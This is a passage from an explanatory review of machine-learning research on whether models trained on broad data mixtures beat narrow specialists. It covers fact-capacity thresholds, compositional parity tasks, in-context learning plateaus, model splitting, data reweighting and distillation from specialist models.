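Gu and colleagues created similar biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They mixed the biographies with educational web pages and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as one about where a person was born, and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly.

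A model with 70 million parameters trained on 320,000 biographies memorized almost none of them when they made up 25% or less of its training data. Accuracy improved steadily once their share passed 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from almost zero at a share of 30% to about 80% at 40%. Accuracy jumped in the same way when the share stayed fixed and the model grew.

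Too little exposure can't explain these failures. Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% and trained the smaller model 16 times as long, for a total of about 3,000 passes over each biography, but its accuracy stayed near zero. The larger model also failed after about 200 passes.

They explain this by treating training as a packing problem, in which the model's limited capacity goes to whatever lowers the average loss most. Extra capacity used for web text lowers the loss a lot at first, then less and less. Each random fact the model learns lowers the loss by the same amount, which is proportional to the share of facts in the mixture.

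A small example shows why this produces a jump. Suppose that facts make up 10% of a mixture and that storing all of them takes 20 units of capacity, each of which lowers the average loss by 0.01. If the model already uses M units for web text, the next unit used for web text lowers the loss by 100/M². This is more than a unit used for facts would lower it until M reaches 100.

| Total capacity | Used for web text | Used for facts |
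|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 150 | 130 | 20 |

A model with 100 units stores no facts, and one with 120 units stores them all. Halving the share of facts to 5% would raise the threshold from 100 to about 145. A specialist trained only on the facts would need 20 units to store them all, so it could beat a generalist five times its size on those facts. The generalist has enough capacity for the facts but benefits more from using it elsewhere. Dalla Riva's rule for dropping distinctions that help only on a rare slice follows the same logic. The generalist's error on the facts is an extreme case of the large error that the e/w bound allows.

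Gu and colleagues proved that an ideal learner with limited capacity behaves in this way. They also derived how the threshold changes with size. If the loss on web text falls in proportion to 1/M^α, then a fact is worth storing only if its frequency in the training data is above a minimum proportional to

1/M^(α+1)

They tested this by giving groups of biographies very different frequencies. The loss on web text gave α = 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152, so a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

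Evidence from released models is consistent with this, though less exact. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on about 14,000 questions, using visits to Wikipedia pages to measure how common each fact was. Within each family, larger models could answer questions about more obscure subjects. The threshold for how common a fact had to be fell roughly as a power of model size, at a rate that differed between families. They also found a threshold for a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line through two points.

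One remedy the theory suggests is to discard part of the slice so that each remaining fact appears more often. The 410-million-parameter model remembered almost none of the 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up as much as 30% of the training mixture. When Gu and colleagues kept only half of the biographies, accuracy on the full set rose to 37%, and the model's general abilities stayed within the limit they had set. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero. Another remedy is to restate facts more briefly. On real Wikipedia biographies, adding short summaries in a fixed format increased the number of facts learned as much as twentyfold, without raising the slice's share of the mixture.

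Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to be less obvious in real collections, which contain facts and skills of varying difficulty. Different parts of a slice could pass their thresholds at different model sizes, so average performance would improve gradually even though each part is learned suddenly. A wide model might match a specialist on the common parts of a slice but have learned almost none of the rare parts.

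Thresholds also make small experiments unreliable guides to large models. Chen and colleagues explain that many methods for choosing a mixture optimize it on a small model and then use the same shares for a large one. This assumes that the best mixture for the small model is also among the best for the large one. But if a slice is below the small model's threshold, the experiment will show no benefit from including it, even if the large model could learn it well. The Apple researchers' finding that less selective filtering works better with more compute is another reason to doubt that results from small models carry over to large ones.

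### Comparing released systems

Users often choose between a general system and a specialised one that differ in size, data and compute. A direct test shows which system does the job better, but rarely whether the breadth of the training data was the reason.

In competitive programming, a newer general model has overtaken an older one with specialised additions. In 2025, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* compared two of the company's models. The older model, o1-ioi, had extra training on programming and used hand-designed procedures to choose among many candidate programs. It ranked around the middle of the field at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The later general model, o3, didn't use those procedures and scored above the gold medal threshold on the same problems. But o3 also had more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward,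 and both models had started with broad training, so the result doesn't compare narrow training with wide training.

In 2024, Jeong and colleagues compared several medical language models with the general models they were built from, which were the same size. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the medical model did significantly better in about 12% of comparisons and significantly worse in about 38%, and the rest were ties. So size can't explain why the general models did so well. However, the general models had probably already trained on a lot of medical text, and the additional medical training may have been poor. This means the study tests the value of extra medical training for a model that already has broad training. PubMedBERT, which had no general training, is a better example of a narrow model.

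Chess engines and language models also differ in how they choose moves. A dedicated engine such as Stockfish searches through millions of positions before it moves, whereas a language model usually plays without such a search. If the engine beats even the newest general model, its search may explain the win as much as its narrow purpose does. A better test of breadth would compare two networks that use the same search, one trained only on chess and the other on chess and other games.

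A recent comparison in biology comes closer to training both models on the same slice data. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a general scientific model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that uses about 22 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. Its developers compared it with Biology-Instruction, a specialised model, on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. Both models trained on the same biological information, although the developers rewrote it in more fluent language for Intern-S1-Pro. Higher scores are better.

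| Task | Biology-Instruction | Intern-S1-Pro | Gap on the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence | 2.57 | 78.14 | −75.57 |
| Enzyme function | 19.79 | 72.70 | −52.91 |
| Protein solubility | 63.02 | 67.60 | −4.58 |
| Protein stability | 60.25 | 60.82 | −0.57 |
| RNA–protein interaction | 74.26 | 58.51 | 15.75 |
| Families of non-coding RNA | 63.09 | 34.50 | 28.59 |
| Average of all 21 tasks | 39.24 | 52.45 | −13.21 |

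The general model did better on 17 of the 21 tasks. Almost half of its average lead comes from protein fluorescence and enzyme function, and without those two tasks the lead would be about 8 points. The specialist seems to have learned almost nothing on fluorescence, which suggests a problem with that model's training more than a general weakness of specialists. The specialist led by a wide margin on two RNA tasks, so the general model's size did not help everywhere.

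The developers credit the result to Intern-S1-Pro's size and its stronger general reasoning. The comparison can't separate the effects of size, reasoning and the rewritten data. That would take a model of the same size trained only on biology, or a model of the specialist's size trained on the full mixture. The developers also say that mixing scientific and general data directly can cause interference. They took steps to prevent this, such as putting different instructions at the start of scientific and general training examples. Like the dataset label in UMA, these instructions indicate which kind of data the model is processing.

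Other general models did much worse on the same biology benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0, Kimi K2.5 scored 10.7 and GPT-5.2 scored 10.2, compared with 39.2 for the specialist. These were among the strongest general models at the start of 2026, but they had probably trained on much less data of this kind and may have been unfamiliar with the answer format. On these tasks, at least, size and broad training did not make up for a lack of data from the slice.

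## Can a narrow skill require wide training?

In earlier comparisons, specialists that lost would usually have done better with more data from their own slice. But in *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) constructed a task that specialists failed to learn even from two billion examples. Networks of the same size often learned it when they were also trained on four simpler tasks. The specialists therefore had enough capacity, but their training did not reach a solution, a possibility that Dalla Riva's theorem does not rule out.

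### A parity made of smaller parities

The *parity* of a set of bits is 0 if it contains an even number of 1s and 1 if it contains an odd number. In a *sparse parity* problem, the answer is the parity of the bits at only some positions in a string, and the network must learn which positions from examples.

Michaud and colleagues combined several of these problems into *compositional multitask sparse parity*. Each input has *control bits*, which indicate the problem to solve, followed by *task bits*. Each control bit has its own group of task-bit positions, and the groups don't overlap. In an *atomic* task, one control bit is on and the answer is the parity of the bits in its group. In a *composite* task, several control bits are on and the answer is the parity of all the bits in their groups.

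In a tiny version with two control bits and six task bits, the first control bit could stand for positions 1 and 4, and the second for positions 2 and 6.

| Control bits | Task bits | Positions that count | Bits in those positions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101101 | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 101101 | 2, 6 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 101101 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The network receives the bits and the answer but not the list of positions. The composite answer in the last row is the parity of the two atomic answers, 0 and 1. A network that can already solve the atomic tasks therefore only has to combine their results.

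The real experiment had four control bits and 64 task bits. Each group had four positions, so the composite task was the parity of 16 of the 64 task bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each from a different random starting point, on equal shares of the composite task and its four atomic tasks. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 × 10⁹ examples. When they trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it within that many examples.

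This comparison gives both kinds of network the same total number of examples, so only a fifth of the wide networks' examples were composite. The wide networks that succeeded usually did so within 2 × 10⁸ examples, about 40 million of them composite. The specialists failed even with fifty times as many composite examples.

One reason is that there are about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A partly correct choice doesn't help either, because the parity of 15 of the right positions predicts the answer no better than chance. Training doesn't try the combinations one at a time, but it needs some signal that it is getting closer, and the composite task provides almost none. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the wide networks compute the four atomic parities in their first hidden layer and combine them in the second, which would make the last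 step about as hard as finding the parity of four bits.

Each composite example amounts to an equation with 64 unknowns, and ordinary algebra could usually find the 16 positions from fewer than 100 of these examples alone. The other tasks are needed because of the way neural networks learn.

The two-layer explanation is probably incomplete. With the same wide training data, 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task. When Michaud and colleagues widened that layer to match the two-layer networks' parameter count, 16 of 40 did. The one-layer networks learned more slowly than the two-layer ones but faster than networks trained only on composite examples. They had no second hidden layer to combine the atomic results, so the simpler tasks must also have helped in some other way.

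Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. They point out that developers can train specialists in many domains without broad data. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to learn from a large collection of text.

### Learning from examples in the input

A less extreme version of the effect appears in *in-context learning*, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences of 120 inputs and their outputs. Each sequence used a new function, such as a weighted sum of ten numbers with new random weights, and the model had to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. When the functions were all of one kind, the loss usually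 barely changed for a long period, called a *plateau*, and then dropped suddenly.

Kim and colleagues trained models on combinations of six kinds of function. Every training step used 64 sequences, divided equally among the kinds, so adding a kind left fewer sequences for the others. For each of four kinds, the table shows how many thousands of steps the models took to escape the plateau, averaged over the combinations that included that kind.

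| Kinds trained together | Parity of 2 bits | Parity of 3 bits | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | 35.6 | 17.1 |
| 2 | 26.5 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The model trained on all six kinds escaped the linear plateau in about a nineteenth of the steps the specialist took, and only a sixth of the sequences in each step were linear. It therefore needed less than 1% as many linear sequences as the specialist.

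During the plateau, the models already distinguished which kind of function a sequence came from. They made the best single prediction for that kind but did not use the examples to identify the particular function. Kim and colleagues suggest that the kinds share a part that is hard to learn, probably a procedure for identifying a function from examples, and that training on several kinds makes this part easier to learn.

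To test this, Kim and colleagues trained a model on one kind of function until it escaped the plateau, then switched to another kind. The second plateau was much shorter than usual, as expected if the model had already learned the shared part. They also tested one candidate for the shared part, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of an item and copy what followed it. Training on this skill first did not significantly shorten the later plateaus, and the researchers leave open what the shared part is.

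The effect also appeared with real words. In one task, the model had to work out from examples which of four words to select. When trained on this task alone, it stayed on the plateau for more than 180,000 steps, but adding an easier version with two words shortened the plateau to 3,200 steps. Combining tasks sometimes helped only one of them. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on quadratic functions together with a task about sequences from random formal grammars, only the quadratic plateau became shorter.

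Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, give a mathematical account for a simplified one-layer transformer learning linear functions. Suppose the functions can vary in 12 directions. One training set varies all 12 equally in every sequence. The other mixes two families of functions, each varying in eight directions, four of them shared. Every sequence in the mixture involves the four shared directions, but each of the other eight matters in only half of them.

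In this analysis, the model learns the shared directions first and the rest soon afterward, and the total time depends mainly on how many directions are shared. The model learns the mixture faster, even though both training sets cover the same 12 directions. Diversity speeds up training here by putting more weight on the directions the tasks share.

### More levels, higher training scores

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues found a related pattern in video games. Their Procgen benchmark has 16 games, and a program can generate practically endless levels for each. They trained networks to play the games on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million steps. A network trained on 100 levels therefore got about 2 million steps per level, while one trained on 100,000 got about 2,000.

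In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels raised the average score on the training levels themselves. This is surprising because more levels should be harder to master, and in ordinary supervised learning, performance on the training examples commonly falls as their number grows.

This comparison is a reasonable but indirect guide to how a widely trained network would do on the narrow network's own levels. The narrow and wide networks played different sets of levels, but the same program generated all of them, and a random set of 100 should be about as hard on average as a set of 100,000.

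Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an "implicit curriculum". Levels vary greatly in difficulty, and a network that learns something general on easier levels can use it on harder ones. Their experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because a larger training set also makes it harder to succeed by memorizing individual levels. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) gives more direct evidence that the order of levels matters. Its method repeatedly estimates which training levels the network can still learn the most from and selects those more often. This improved performance on new levels in 10 of the 16 games.

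### Which extra tasks help language models?

Two studies from 2025 found similar effects in language models, but also found that some additions to the training data did not help. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models from scratch on arithmetic with remainders. In addition modulo 20, for example, 15 + 9 = 4, because 24 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20. The study measured the smallest model that could learn each operation, alone or with others.

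Addition was among the hardest operations to learn alone. Training on multiplication as well reduced the model size needed for addition by a factor of 3.6 on average, but only when the modulus was not a prime number. Training on a task that alternates addition and subtraction did not help, even though that task looks more like addition than multiplication does.

Both and colleagues attribute this to how the models represent numbers. Multiplication with a non-prime modulus leads a model to group numbers by properties such as odd and even, which are also useful for addition. To test the general idea, they scrambled the addition table so that its answers followed no arithmetic rule. Training models to find the maximum and the median had helped them learn ordinary addition, but it made the scrambled version harder to learn.

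Training on a suitable additional task reduced the capacity the model needed for addition rather than competing for it, presumably because the model learned a more efficient method than memorizing the addition table.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried to teach a language model to find a path through a graph using reinforcement learning. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already had general training. The graph had ten branches leading out from a central point, each ten points long, and the model received a reward only for a completely correct path. It never found one by chance, so it had no rewards to learn from. Three methods designed for problems with rare rewards also failed.

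Making half of the training graphs easier, with five branches of five points, solved the problem, and the model eventually found the correct path in about 85% of the hard graphs. Using other easy graphs for that half did not help. With two branches of five points, the model often explored only two branches before answering, even on graphs with ten. With five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly and showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs.

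### Breadth, parts or order?

All three of Prakash and Buvanesh's mixtures contained one hard task and one easy task, so the amount of breadth can't explain why only one of them worked. The easy graphs in the successful mixture required the model to search several branches and back out of wrong ones, as the hard graphs did. A model trained only on these easier graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning the right component skill rather than from training on a mixture.

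Wide training could slow learning if the tasks share no skills. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, analysed an earlier version of the parity task in which only one control bit is ever on, so the skills are independent. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its share of the training data. Adding four unrelated skills in equal shares would therefore make the original skill take five times as long to learn. The model assumes this independence, but after they fitted it to the first skill, it predicted when a real network would learn four others.

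There is also evidence that learning the parts first can replace training on everything at once. Both and colleagues trained a model on addition and multiplication together, then gradually shifted to addition alone. It reached more than 95% accuracy, while a model trained only on addition stayed at about 15%. Kim and colleagues' experiment with switching from one kind of function to another also supports this conclusion.

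However, Kim and colleagues' table suggests that order is not the only factor. Even the fastest of the six kinds took 9,700 steps on average to escape its plateau when trained alone, while a model trained on all six together escaped every plateau within about 3,200. By then, a model trained on one kind at a time would normally still be on its first plateau. Training on several related tasks together seems to make their shared part easier to find, though this benefit comes from the tasks being related, not from variety in general.

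The parity task would allow a cleaner test, because the composite task uses only 16 of the 64 positions and the other 48 could supply atomic tasks that look the same but are unrelated to it. An experimenter could give every network the same total number of examples and compare four kinds of training.

| Training data | Number of tasks | Includes the right parts | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite task only | 1 | no | – |
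| Composite task and its four parts | 5 | yes | mixed |
| Composite task and four unrelated parities | 5 | no | mixed |
| The four parts, then the composite task | 5 | yes | parts first |

Michaud and colleagues ran the first two. If breadth itself helps, training on the unrelated parities should help about as much as training on the right parts. If only the parts matter, networks trained with the unrelated parities should fail like the specialists. A partial improvement would suggest that training on any parity helps, which might also explain why the networks with one hidden layer benefited.

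The last row would use the same examples as the second, in a different order. If it worked equally well, the network would need to train on the right atomic tasks, but not at the same time as the composite task. Even when training mixed the tasks, the networks learned the atomic ones before the composite one.

Wide training could still be the practical choice even if a model needs only the simpler skills that make up a task. Michaud and colleagues knew the parts of their task because they designed it, but nobody has a complete list of the simpler skills that chemistry or programming depends on. A wide mixture may include the necessary skills without the developer having to identify them, though the model would also train on much that doesn't help.

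## Can training in stages give both advantages?

A wide mixture can teach a model skills it would struggle to learn from the slice alone, while narrow training avoids interference. Developers hope to get both benefits by training a model on the mixture first and then on the slice. For example, after Narayanan and colleagues trained their wide speech recogniser further on only 10 hours of telephone speech, it did slightly better than a specialist trained on 700 hours.

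Hernandez and colleagues named this kind of saving in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). The *effective data transferred* is the extra slice data that a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would need to match the model that had the wide stage. For the telephone recogniser, it was at least 690 hours. Hernandez and colleagues trained models on English text and fine-tuned them on Python programs. When Python was scarce, the effective data transferred was roughly proportional to

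F^0.18 × N^0.38

where F is the amount of Python and N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore got about 2.4 times as much from its wide training. Ten times as much Python raised the figure by only about half, so the wide stage contributed a shrinking share of the total. With plenty of Python, small models even did slightly worse after training on English than they did from scratch.

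This measure leaves out the cost of the wide stage. That suits a developer who downloads a trained model, but a developer who pays for both stages has to decide when to switch to the narrow data.

### One model becomes sixteen

Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple studied this decision in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026), for a developer who wants good performance on many slices. They divided a large collection of web text into 16 clusters of roughly equal size, grouping passages with similar embeddings. They trained one model on D tokens from the whole collection, made 16 copies of it, and trained each copy on D′ tokens from a different cluster, for a total of D + 16D′ tokens. A *router* compares the opening words of each new text with the centre of each cluster and sends the whole text to the nearest cluster's model.

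A token in the shared stage trains all 16 future models, while a token after the split trains only one. Splitting is therefore better once a token from a cluster lowers the loss on that cluster more than 16 times as much as a token of mixed text does. Because one mixed token in 16 comes from the cluster, the two options would be equally good if the other 15 neither helped nor hurt. To a first approximation, then, the best time to split is when text from the other clusters starts to do more harm than good.

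The largest experiment had a budget of 720 billion tokens, 340 billion of them in the shared stage. If the clusters are equal in size, the models' training data breaks down as follows.

| Model | Tokens from its own cluster | Tokens from other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 45 billion | 675 billion |
| Each of the 16 split models | 45 billion | 319 billion |
| A specialist with no shared stage | 45 billion | 0 |

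Seto and colleagues compared all three approaches with matched slice data, using models with 1.3 billion parameters and smaller budgets of 120 to 360 billion tokens. Specialists with no shared stage did much worse than the single model. Splitting after about 40 billion tokens gave results similar to the single model's. Splitting later gave better results, up to a point after which the advantage shrank. Outside text therefore helped early in training but hurt later.

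But when models with 125 million parameters were trained for far longer than usual for their size, specialists with no shared stage did better than the single model at the largest training budgets. This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' formula, in which breadth hurts small models trained on a lot of data.

### The scaling law

To predict the best time to split, Seto and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss on one cluster:

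L = E₀ + E₁ + A/(D′^a + cD^b) + B/N^κ

As in the multilingual scaling law, E₀ is the loss that always remains, and the last two terms are the losses due to limited data and limited model size. Shared tokens and cluster tokens both reduce the data term, and the constants a, b and c determine how strongly each kind reduces it. If either kind is absent, the data term becomes an ordinary scaling law for the other.

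The unusual term is E₁, the extra loss from having to serve all the clusters with one model:

E₁ = E_p × 1/(1 + (N/N_s)^γ) × 1/(1 + (D′/D_s)^δ)

Without cluster training, D′ is zero and the last fraction equals 1. More shared training can't reduce E₁, so a model of fixed size that trains only on the mixture levels off at a higher loss than a specialist. E₁ shrinks as the model trains on its own cluster and as the model grows, because a larger model has more room for every cluster. The fraction containing N equals one half when N equals N_s, and the one containing D′ equals one half when D′ equals D_s.

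The formula also implies that with unlimited cluster text, the final loss does not depend on the length of the shared stage. Seto and colleagues required this of the formula, so the fit is not evidence for it. This implication would probably be false for the composite parity task, which networks did not learn from the slice alone.

Seto and colleagues fitted the formula to 652 measurements from models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. It then predicted the loss of models with 2.7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.012. However, several constants have overlapping effects, and quite different values can fit the data almost equally well, so the researchers had to restrict the constants to plausible ranges. The formula is therefore better for forecasting the total loss than for measuring how much of it comes from interference.

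According to the fitted formula, larger models need more shared tokens before splitting becomes worthwhile, as one would expect if they suffer less from the other clusters' data. At equal compute, the best shared stage took 47% of the budget for the model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 63% for the one with 2.7 billion.

The best time to split is later than the first point at which splitting helps, though. As the total training budget grows, the best shared stage uses more tokens but a smaller share of the budget. This is probably because training on one cluster has diminishing returns, so a developer with enough budget for long specialisation also benefits from a better starting point.

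### Two phonebooks

Seto and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that makes the trade-off easier to see. They invented two phonebooks of 80,000 entries, each pairing a random six-letter name with a random 22-digit number. They trained a transformer with 12.9 million parameters on both books, then made two copies of it and trained one on each book. The books shared 0%, 50% or 100% of their entries.

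When the books were identical, more shared training was always better, since there was nothing to specialise in. With 0% or 50% overlap and 100,000 training steps in total, recall was highest when the shared stage took up 20% to 40% of the steps. Longer shared stages lowered accuracy, which reached zero when they took up nearly all the training. With 200,000 steps the pattern was similar, except that splitting at or near the start of training also gave perfect recall.

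The shared stage helped even when the books had no entries in common, so the benefit can't have come from shared facts. Perhaps the model learned how to look up a number from a name, a skill needed for both books. This would resemble the plateaus in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where tasks appeared to share a part that was hard to learn.

Seto and colleagues attribute the later failure to the two books together containing too much information for one model, but training time may have been a greater limit than capacity. The 160,000 numbers contain about 12 million bits, and at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of two bits per parameter, the model could store more than twice that many.

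Real text gave a similar result. Seto and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on three pairs of web clusters. For the most similar pair, the loss fell as the shared stage grew longer. For the other two pairs, which were less similar, it mostly rose.

### What splitting saves and costs

Seto and colleagues compared single and split models at equal training compute, enough to train a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens. The scores are the average percentage of correct answers across eight benchmarks.

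| Parameters in the model that runs | One model | Sixteen split models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 62.3 | 64.3 |
| 2.7 billion | 64.2 | 65.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 65.1 | – |

Splitting improved the scores about as much as doubling the model's size did. The split 2.7-billion-parameter models scored slightly better than the single 6.7-billion-parameter model, but the difference could be due to chance. The improvement was clearer on specialised text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), fell from 5.76 to 4.85 on legal documents and from 11.01 to 9.92 on scientific papers, but only from 8.14 to 7.81 on mathematics problems.

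Seto and colleagues' headline claim is much larger. They say that at large compute budgets, a single model needs up to 50 times as much data to match split models of the same size, if the split is at the best point. The longest single-model run they describe had 720 billion tokens, so the figure must be an extrapolation for any large budget.

The multiple is so high because, under the formula, E₁ makes a single model of fixed size level off at a higher loss than the split models. As the split models approach that loss, the single model needs more and more data to match them, and once they pass it, no amount of data is enough. A developer with 50 times the data would train a larger model, so the equal-compute table is a better guide to the practical benefit.

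The developer must also store 16 models. At the 1.3-billion-parameter size, they total about 21 billion parameters, although only one model runs for any given text. Storing fewer models lowers accuracy somewhat. In an experiment with a budget of 150 billion tokens and a long shared stage, routing among all 16 gave an average accuracy of 61.5%. Keeping the seven models most relevant to the benchmarks gave 61.0%, and keeping only the two most relevant to MMLU gave 59.6%.

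Routing causes some errors too. The cluster chosen from the first 32 tokens of a document, about 24 words, matched the one chosen from the whole document 88% of the time. The match rate was 48% with 8 tokens and above 99% with 128. The router also assigns each document to a single model, which could work poorly when the text changes subject partway through.

The number of clusters does not matter very much. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a short shared stage, 4 clusters worked better than 16 or 64, but 16 did as well as 4 when the shared stage was longer. In a 2.7-billion-parameter model, 64 clusters did best by a small margin.

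Splitting may also help less when a model already divides its parameters among specialised parts. When Seto and colleagues split a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, its average perplexity fell by just 2.2%. About 40% of the total reduction came from a single cluster.

### When the slice has little text

In the largest run, each split model trained on about 24 billion tokens from its own cluster after the split. Many specialised subjects have far less text than that. In *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling*, Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024) proposed using a subject's small collection of text only to choose which general text to train on.

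Their method starts by dividing a general web collection of more than 30 trillion tokens into clusters of similar passages, usually about 260,000 of them. It counts how often the slice's own examples fall into each cluster, then draws general text from the clusters in the same proportions. If 5% of the medical examples fall into a cluster that holds 0.01% of the web text, passages from that cluster become 500 times as common in training as they are in the collection. In symbols, the weight of cluster c is

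w(c) = P(c | slice) / P(c | general)

This is Shimodaira's weighting for covariate shift, applied to clusters instead of single examples. The small slice collection only has to supply the cluster frequencies. The model learns from text in the much larger general collection, so it doesn't have to train on the same few documents thousands of times.

The method assumes that slice text and general text in the same cluster are alike. But a medical paper and a web page about the same disease may differ in style and detail. Smaller clusters make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer slice examples for estimating each cluster's frequency. Grangier and colleagues used as little as 14 million tokens of slice text. That is about 13,700 passages of 1,024 tokens, enough to cover at most about one in twenty of the 260,000 clusters.

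Models with 1.3 billion parameters predicted medical papers, encyclopedia articles, and questions and answers about programming better when trained on the reweighted text than when trained on the ordinary web collection. The method also did better than selecting text with a classifier or adjusting the mixture during training to match the slice. Unlike BETR, which keeps only the highest-ranked documents, it is designed to reproduce the proportions of topics within the slice.

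The medical version of the reweighted model had lower perplexity than the ordinary model on 97.3% of the medical papers, but higher perplexity on 95.9% of the general web text. Grangier and colleagues attribute the gain to capacity that the model no longer used for the excluded text.

The advantage remained after they fine-tuned both models on real slice text, so the method can serve as the first of two stages. The best length for the second stage depended on how much slice text was available. It was 3% of the training steps with 14 million tokens and 100% with 26.7 billion, which means that with the larger amount, training on the slice from the start was best. This agrees with Hernandez and colleagues' finding that wide training matters less as slice data becomes plentiful.

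### Specialists first

Some developers create specialists and then combine their abilities in one model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes making specialists for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, and several kinds of multi-step tool use. They all started from the same widely trained model, so they were not strictly narrow models. Each went through large-scale reinforcement learning in its own domain. The specialists then wrote training examples for the final model, a process called *distillation*.

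The researchers report that a model trained on these examples performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap, but they give no scores alongside this claim. The final reinforcement learning covered reasoning, tool use and general helpfulness together, because training on them one after another often makes a model forget earlier abilities. Matching the specialists therefore took their examples and additional compute beyond that used to train them.

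*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the joint reinforcement learning with *on-policy distillation*, using more than ten specialists as teachers. The student writes its own answer, and at each token, training moves its probabilities for what comes next toward the teacher's. The student therefore practises on the situations that its own mistakes lead to, which might never occur in the teacher-written text used for ordinary distillation.

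With N teachers, the quantity to minimize is

w₁ KL(student ‖ teacher₁) + … + w_N KL(student ‖ teacher_N)

The weights reflect the importance of each teacher. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. In this direction, it penalizes a student heavily for choosing tokens that the teacher would almost never choose. If a teacher gives 99% to one token and 1% to another, while the student gives each of them 50%, the penalty is 1.61. If the teacher gives two tokens 50% each and the student always picks the first, the penalty is only 0.69. The student can therefore learn one good way to answer without copying every alternative.

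Many developers estimate this penalty from the one token the student wrote. DeepSeek's researchers found this estimate noisy enough to make training unstable, so they compare probabilities over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. The student is meant to learn mathematics from the mathematics expert and programming from the programming expert. The researchers write that this method largely avoids the drop in performance that often follows when developers average the specialists' weights or run reinforcement learning on every domain at once. As with the earlier model, their account of the method gives no figure for the remaining gap between the student and the experts.

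### Keeping the specialists separate

A much smaller study, *KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026), gives a direct comparison. Kumaresan started from an early version of Pythia-410M, a general language model with 410 million parameters, and trained three copies for 2,000 steps each, one on program code, one on science questions and one on fiction. He combined them with a router that learned how much weight to give each copy's prediction. He also trained a joint model for 6,000 steps on equal parts of all three kinds of data, so it saw about as much of each kind as that kind's specialist did. The table shows the losses.

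| Test | Specialist | Fused model | Joint model | Gap on the slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.879 | 1.879 | 1.964 | 0.085 |
| Science | 2.557 | 2.557 | 2.639 | 0.082 |
| Fiction | 2.219 | 2.219 | 2.083 | −0.136 |
| Average | – | 2.218 | 2.229 | – |

The fused model matched every specialist because the router gave the right one more than 99.9% of the weight. The joint model did worse on code and science because of interference, but it did better on fiction, which Kumaresan attributes to the regularizing effect of the other text. The two models' averages differ by less than 0.5%. With medical, legal and patent text, the fused model's average loss was 1.8% lower than the joint model's.

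His main figure, a 7.7% improvement over the best single specialist, uses a baseline that is easier to beat. That baseline averages each specialist's loss over all three subjects, including the two that the specialist did not train on.

The fused model also takes a lot of computation to use, since all the specialists must run on every token. Three specialists take about three times the computation of one, and 20 take about 20 times. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the mixed data, improved on the same baseline by 10.9%, which was more than the fused model did. Kumaresan therefore presents fusion mainly as a way for organisations to cooperate without sharing private data.

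Routing was not always reliable either. In an experiment with Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and code, the Yoruba specialist lowered perplexity on Yoruba text from 41.9 to 7.7. But in one of three runs, the router sent Yoruba text to the Tamil specialist, and perplexity stayed at 41.5. Specialists also combine less well if they train for too long. The fused model's improvement over the original model peaked at 17.7% after 5,000 steps of specialist training and fell to 14.7% after 20,000. Freezing the first four layers, so that all the specialists shared them, reduced the drop.

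### Forgetting

A model that trains on one slice of the data after wide training can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This forgetting does little harm when a router sends each text to the right specialist, but it matters a great deal when one model has to handle every kind of text.

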